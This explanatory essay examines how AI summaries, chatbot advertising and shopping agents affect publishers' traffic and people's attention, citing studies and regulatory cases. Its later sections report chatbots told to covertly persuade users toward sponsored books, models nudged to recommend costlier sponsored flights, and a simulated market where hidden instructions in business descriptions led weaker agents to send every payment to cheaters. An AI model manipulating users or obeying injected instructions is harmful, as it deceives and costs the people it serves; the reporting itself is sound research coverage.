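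Blocking AI crawlers does not keep a site out of AI Overviews, because Google builds them from its ordinary search index. Until 2026, a site could stay out only by leaving Google Search or by removing the text below its links in search results. Removing the text also reduced traffic. When Google tested a similar display in 2019, traffic to news publishers fell by 45%.

Publishers objected that Google required sites to supply content for its summaries if they wanted to appear in search. On 31 August 2026, after a British order, Google gave all websites a setting that removes them from its AI features. Google says using the setting does not affect a site's ranking.

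Hardly any site seems to have used the setting in the first eleven weeks. Outsiders cannot see who has switched it on, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in the top ten but were no longer cited in summaries. The sample included about 22,000 sites that blocked AI crawlers and 180,000 that did not. After a week, at least 99.5% of the sites with enough citations to check still appeared in summaries, including those that blocked AI crawlers. By mid-November, the share of sites without citations had not risen.

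Liu checked the method on Zyppy, a search consultancy that announced it had opted out for most of September. Shortly before the opt-out, summaries cited Zyppy on six of the ten results pages where it ranked. During the opt-out, they cited it on none of seven. The method could still miss sites that withdrew only some of their pages.

One reason for a website to stay in AI Overviews is that it gains almost nothing by leaving on its own. Google can still write the summary from other pages, and people who read it still have less reason to click. The site also loses the visits its citation would have brought, though these are few, since Agarwal and Sen found that links inside the summaries received only about 8% of all clicks. Websites might all do better if they left together, much as students who did not want to be the only ones without TikTok were willing to pay for everyone to leave.

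Liu concludes that the threat of losing search traffic was not what kept most sites in the summaries. The old rule may still have weakened their bargaining position, because a publisher can demand payment only if it can credibly refuse to supply its work. The new setting makes refusal possible, but this gives little leverage to a recipe site that Google can replace with fifty others. It gives more to a newspaper with an exclusive story, or to a large group of publishers acting together.

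Google pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer, according to trade press reports from September 2026 cited by Liu. Other AI companies have more reason to pay for access, because they cannot offer comparable search traffic in return. Agarwal and Sen worry that licensing will favour large publishers with the power to negotiate. Licensing also does not replace the chance to turn a visitor into a regular reader.

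### Regulators and courts

Britain has gone furthest in regulating how Google uses publishers' content in AI features. On 3 June 2026 its Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from these features without a penalty in search. By March 2027, Google must also let them exclude individual pages. More sites might then withhold content, since a publisher could exclude its investigations and leave its weather page available. The order does not set a price for the content that publishers let Google use.

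The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews without letting them refuse. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked publishers about Google's new opt-out setting in the summer of 2026, with answers due by 28 August. Five French publishers' groups have since added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). If the Commission finds against Google, it could fine the company up to 10% of its global annual revenue. It had not announced a decision by late November.

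In July 2026, in a separate case, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Google Search favours Google's own shopping, flight and hotel services over those of competitors. The Commission fined Google €460 million, but its finding does not cover AI Overviews, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. It has therefore not ruled on whether Google also favours itself unlawfully by placing its summaries above other sites' links.

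In the United States, the education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media sued Google in 2025 because they had no way to refuse AI summaries of their pages. A federal court dismissed both cases in 2026, and both companies have appealed. Press Gazette, which Liu cites, reports that Penske lost because it had never made a formal agreement with Google. Websites had let Google use their pages in return for visitors for more than two decades, but only by custom. Google's summaries still cite both companies as often as before.

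### Whether summaries save attention, and who pays for the sources

By Simon's rule, a summary saves attention only if it replaces more reading than it adds. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, every 100 summaries prevented about 25 visits. If each visit would have taken a minute, the summaries saved time only if people spent less than 15 seconds reading each one. The one-minute figure is a guess. Summaries may also save more time than this estimate implies, because people who see no summary spend time looking through the results.

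Clicks cannot show whether the summaries help people, because those who leave without clicking may have found their answer or given up. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) calls leaving with an answer "good abandonment" and describes a way to estimate it from searches judged by human reviewers. The satisfaction survey suggests that the summaries save people little effort, or at least too little for them to remember. A reader who stops at the summary also depends on one account of what the sources say, as Simon's twelve managers depended on their analyst.

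In Simon's example, the managers' organisation presumably paid both the analyst and the writers of the ten reports, so the writers did not lose income when the managers read only the summary. Many websites, by contrast, earn their income from visits, and a good summary means some of those visits never happen. Even Wikipedia, which carries no advertising, may suffer if its volunteers write less when fewer people read their work.

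If visits keep falling, someone else will have to pay for the websites, or there will be fewer of them. Readers could pay through subscriptions, but search is one of the main ways new readers find a site. Google can afford to pay, and it needs pages to summarise. But competing AI companies use many of the same pages, so Google's payments would benefit them too. The traffic studies cover too short a period to show how many sites will stop publishing.

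## Chatbots that carry advertising and agents that read for people

Chatbots are expensive to run, and many of their users pay nothing. Since February 2026 OpenAI has covered part of the cost by showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which gives users more to look at. AI agents, which search, compare and buy on someone's behalf, could instead reduce how much people have to read.

### Advertisements below the answer

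OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the more expensive plans have no ads, and people on the free plan can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI labels the ads as sponsored and keeps them separate from the answer. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads, so someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, but not the conversations. OpenAI shows no ads to users it believes are under 18, and none near subjects such as health and politics.

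OpenAI also promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. An executive told Search Engine Land that the model has no information about whether an ad is present and cannot refer to it unless the user asks about it. This should prevent answers from favoring a particular advertiser. But OpenAI still has an incentive to show more ads, and it decides how long answers are and how often ChatGPT suggests a follow-up question, both of which could affect how many ads people see.

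The business has grown quickly. At launch, advertisers had to spend at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand impressions, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. By May, American businesses of any size could buy ads themselves and reach people who had not logged in, as Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reports. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published at the end of August, reports advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and says that most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. With over a billion weekly users, that is about $1 per user per year, though many of them lived in countries without ads. The $1 billion is also less than a tenth of 1% of the world's advertising revenue. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT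 Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

That month OpenAI also announced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes this as advertising in the processing time between prompts. The choice is shrewd because someone waiting for a picture has attention to spare.

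OpenAI said in March that advertising had not affected its measures of users' trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads. Few dismissals could also mean that people didn't notice the ads. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in April 2025, before ChatGPT had advertising, in which 64.6% called ads in chatbots' responses unacceptable. The sample is very small, and people often put up with things they say they object to.

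Some rivals have rejected advertising. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. It argued that people tell chatbots personal things, and that advertising would give a company reasons to steer conversations towards a purchase or to prolong them. By then Perplexity, an AI search company, was phasing out its ads because its executives worried that users would start to doubt its answers. Both companies sell subscriptions, so refusing ads may also be good marketing. The largest sellers of search advertising do put ads in their AI products. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google places ads above, below and in some countries inside its AI Overviews, and Microsoft shows them in its Copilot products.

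### Selling what people plan to do

In December 2024 Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, of the University of Cambridge, argued that AI companies could sell signals of what people plan to do, which would be more valuable than attention. They call this market an "intention economy". Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy?* (2025) quotes their example of a film ticket. An advertiser can already buy a place on someone's screen tonight. With a chatbot, it might also bid for a later moment, when the user mentions feeling overworked and the chatbot offers to book the film they had talked about. The chatbot could adapt its wording to the user's vocabulary, politics and liking for flattery.

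They predict that companies will use chatbots to learn what people intend and to change those intentions.

Their evidence for either was thin. The Inquirer's *AI-driven ‘intention economy’ might manipulate user decisions* mentions a 2023 post in which OpenAI asked for "data that expresses human intention". Millennium Post's *Converting thoughts into currency* covers another of their examples, Apple's App Intents, which lets apps offer actions to the Siri assistant. Both have an innocent explanation, since an assistant has to work out what people want before it can help them. Chaudhary and Penn themselves described the intention economy as "more aspiration than reality".

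The prediction about learning intentions looks better two years later, because OpenAI infers what people plan to buy and earns money from doing so. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets a user's intent over several turns of conversation and runs the ad auctions. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*, an OpenAI executive said in August that 20% of ChatGPT's users show "commercial intent".

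But search engines have done much the same for years. Someone who types "emergency plumber" has stated an intention. In a chat, the same person might add that the flat is rented, the landlord is away and they can spend $150. The extra detail is far more useful to an advertiser, but the difference is one of degree. Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, was only partly persuaded that the intention economy is new, and pointed out that Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described the manipulation of people's desires in 1957.

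Penn warned in a statement from the University of Cambridge that people's motivations would become "the new currency". This repeats Goldhaber's mistake of treating attention as a currency, because advertisers who want access to people's intentions pay OpenAI in dollars.

### A chatbot told to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether chatbots can change what people choose. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored", so about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

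The table shows how often participants chose a sponsored book and how well they could tell which books the system had promoted. The second figure is the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants, with those who noticed no promotion counted as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
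|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The conversation itself made little difference, since the gap between the search page and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade users more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. The labels and the warning did not significantly reduce that share, although they helped people identify the sponsored books.

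The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often added caveats to descriptions of unsponsored books. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book. Readers who know that a bookshop is praising its own stock may discount the praise, but they will find it harder to notice when a rival book gets only a brief, flat description.

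Salvi and colleagues think the chatbots produced genuine conviction, because people who had been persuaded were no more likely than others to swap their book for $1. This is a weak test, because more than 60% of participants in every group took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. People who prefer a dollar to the book they have just chosen do not seem to care much which book they get, and may be easy to steer. Someone choosing a car or a pension might resist more, or at least look elsewhere, which the researchers had asked participants not to do.

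OpenAI keeps ads outside ChatGPT's answers, so its present advertising is closer to the experiment's neutral chatbot, which had a small effect, than to the persuasive one. The experiment does show how much a company could gain by removing that separation. Persuasion raised the number of sponsored choices from 268 to 612 per 1,000 shoppers. If sponsors paid $2 for each sale, the company would earn $688 more per 1,000 shoppers.

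Users can defend themselves to some extent by asking for a table, though few people who trust a recommendation will do so. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier finding that most of 23 models, when their operator gently nudged them, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A short request for a table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. A table puts both prices side by side, which leaves less room for selective description.

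### What shopping agents pick

The phrase "intention economy" once meant nearly the opposite. *Where the Intention Economy Beats the Attention Economy*, on downes.ca, describes a market in which free customers are worth more than captive ones. Buyers there would say what they wanted, and sellers would compete to supply it. The article criticizes the attention economy for treating people as a passive resource. Few shoppers have time to collect and compare bids for a pair of shoes, but an AI agent could do it for them.

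How well such an agent would choose is less certain. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked AI models to buy ordinary goods such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" at random. Because they did this about 500 times for each type of product, they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

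Suppose an agent would pick a certain product 10% of the time. The table shows how one change would alter that figure. The first row is calculated from the researchers' estimates and ignores the effect on the product that moves down.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
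| Raise rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but their column biases differed. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. A product that Claude picked 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be picked five times as often near the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which remained when they received a plain text list instead of a page.

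The agents marked products down slightly for being sponsored, but advertisers pay mainly for a better position, which can outweigh that penalty. By the same estimates, a product that paid to move from the bottom row to a labelled place in the top row would go from 10% to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, though it would gain hardly anything with Gemini.

Sellers could also influence the agents without paying for position. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the rest helped enough to raise the average product's share of purchases by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover.

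These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may choose better, but they may not be more predictable. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A shop that had arranged its page to suit the preview would then have had the wrong layout.

### Taking the first offer

In Allouah's shop, the agent only had to read a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The larger version had 300 businesses and 100 customers, each of whom wanted particular dishes or building services. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and extras such as parking, received offers and paid for one. A purchase counted as useful only if it met every requirement, in which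 case the customer's gain was its value minus its price.

The best models came close to the greatest possible gain when the researchers gave agents the three best matches. When agents had to find the businesses themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, which may explain some of its drop. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

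Agents also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired builders (60% against 13.3%).

Taking the first offer cost the customer nothing if the businesses were identical, as they were in a related test of search order. In a real market, it could be expensive. Suppose one builder's agent quotes $900 within a second and another quotes $700 a minute later. A customer's agent that accepts the first offer immediately overpays by $200, and builders learn to spend money on faster replies instead of better prices. This ought to be easy to fix, because an agent loses almost nothing by waiting. A marketplace could, for instance, hold all offers for five minutes and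 deliver them together.

Some businesses in the simulation cheated by inventing awards, frightening customers about rivals or hiding instructions to the agent in their descriptions. The hidden instructions sometimes led weaker models, including GPT-4o, to send every payment to the cheating businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks.

### Advertisements for agents to read

Outside the laboratory, companies have begun to sell advertising aimed at agents. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined services that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. An agent might use these services to look up flights or compare prices. In November 2026 the researchers found signs of advertising in only 579 of 101,363 openly accessible services, or 0.57%. Services that require a login could carry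 more.

The market is therefore small, but 173 advertising networks already hope to supply it. Most of the ads the researchers could trace to a source were links that earn the service's operator a commission. Such links do not always distort the results, because the operator might have listed the same products without a commission.

Disclosure was poor. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid where they led. Even when an ad is labelled, the user may not see the label, because the agent reads it and then writes its own answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that services attach a standard label to each ad, which the user's software could display regardless of what the agent wrote.

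They also describe a 2026 experiment by Wadi and Ma on how agents respond to such labels. As in Allouah's shop, agents were less likely to choose a sponsored item, but the effect was weaker when they were told they worked for a booking platform. How advertising affects an agent may therefore depend on whom it works for.

An ad on an ordinary web page earns little if only an agent reads the page. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) considers two remedies. Companies that run agents could show publishers' ads to users and share the revenue, or the law could require them to show the ads, as some television systems must carry certain channels. Under either remedy, users would again see some of the ads that their agents had spared them.

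### Does delegation end the scarcity of attention?

One argument that agents reduce the demand on people's attention is that they save reading time. If an offer takes 30 seconds to read, a person needs more than eight hours to read a thousand. An agent can read them all and return three, which the person can read in a minute and a half. The agent easily meets Simon's condition that a new system should absorb more information than it sends out.

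Goldhaber thought machines could never relieve the shortage of attention, because only a being that wants attention can give it. That may be true of an audience for poetry, but an agent comparing insurance policies only needs to find the better one, whether or not it attends to them in Goldhaber's sense. People can also buy more machine reading, which they cannot do with their own attention. *Magentic Marketplace* shows that the agents of 2025 did not always benefit from having more to read, but that looks like a fault engineers can correct, unlike the limits of a human brain.

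The first difficulty is that people have to say what they want, and they often find out by looking. Someone who asks for "a good fitness watch" leaves most of the decision to the agent. Given that sort of request, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The imagined customer was the same, so the difference came from the language models. An agent can ask questions, but its choice of questions also affects the decision. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study how a company could steer people by choosing what its agent asks. For example, an agent that asks about screen size but never about battery life will tend to sell watches with large screens.

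People must also check the agent's result, which is easy for some errors and nearly impossible for others. A buyer can see at a glance that a pair of shoes is the right size and costs less than $80, but would have to repeat the search to find out whether the agent missed a better pair.

Checking can use up the time that delegation saves. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes to do and 2 minutes to check. Someone with ten such tasks a week saves three hours by delegating them. But if delegation is so convenient that the person hands over a hundred tasks a week, checking them takes 200 minutes, as long as doing the original ten. The person gets much more done but has no more attention left over.

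Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu generalise this point in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). In their economic model, AI makes work ever cheaper to produce, while people's capacity to verify it grows far more slowly and becomes the main limit on growth. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how long people spend checking. Galdin and Silbert's study of freelance coding jobs provides some evidence of such a limit, since employers considered a smaller share of applications once ChatGPT made them easy to write.

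People can avoid checking everything by inspecting one purchase in ten, returning what they dislike, or asking a second company's agent for its opinion. These methods work well for toothpaste but less well for choosing a surgeon or a house, where one mistake is serious and hard to reverse. Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents assist people with high-stakes purchases instead of replacing them.

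People who check their agents' work less have to trust them more, and sellers have good reason to exploit that trust. Sellers already know how to rewrite descriptions for agents, and they could learn to reply first or pay for a better place in a list. Some of the competition for people's attention would then become competition to influence their agents. Buyers might still be better off, because sellers can't exploit tiredness or insecurity about body image in an agent. But an agent has the same weaknesses for everyone who uses it, so a seller who learns how to influence one popular model can reach millions of customers with the same trick, whereas an advertisement that works on one person often fails on another.

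Who pays for the agent matters most. A person who pays $20 a month for one can expect it to look for the cheapest flight. If the agent is free and its maker sells advertising, the maker may earn more from a more expensive flight, and most of Salvi's participants would not have noticed. Competition between agents might limit this, but only if customers can tell which agents serve them well.

Delegation should therefore save a lot of attention on routine purchases with clear requirements and little at stake. It will save less when people have to discover what they want or enjoy choosing.

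Even a perfect agent would leave attention scarce in the economist's sense, because people would have other uses for the time it saved. Someone who no longer spends Saturday morning comparing insurance can see a friend or watch videos, but still cannot give full attention to both. The saved time might go to other apps, as happened when people left Instagram, and services funded by advertising would compete just as hard for it.
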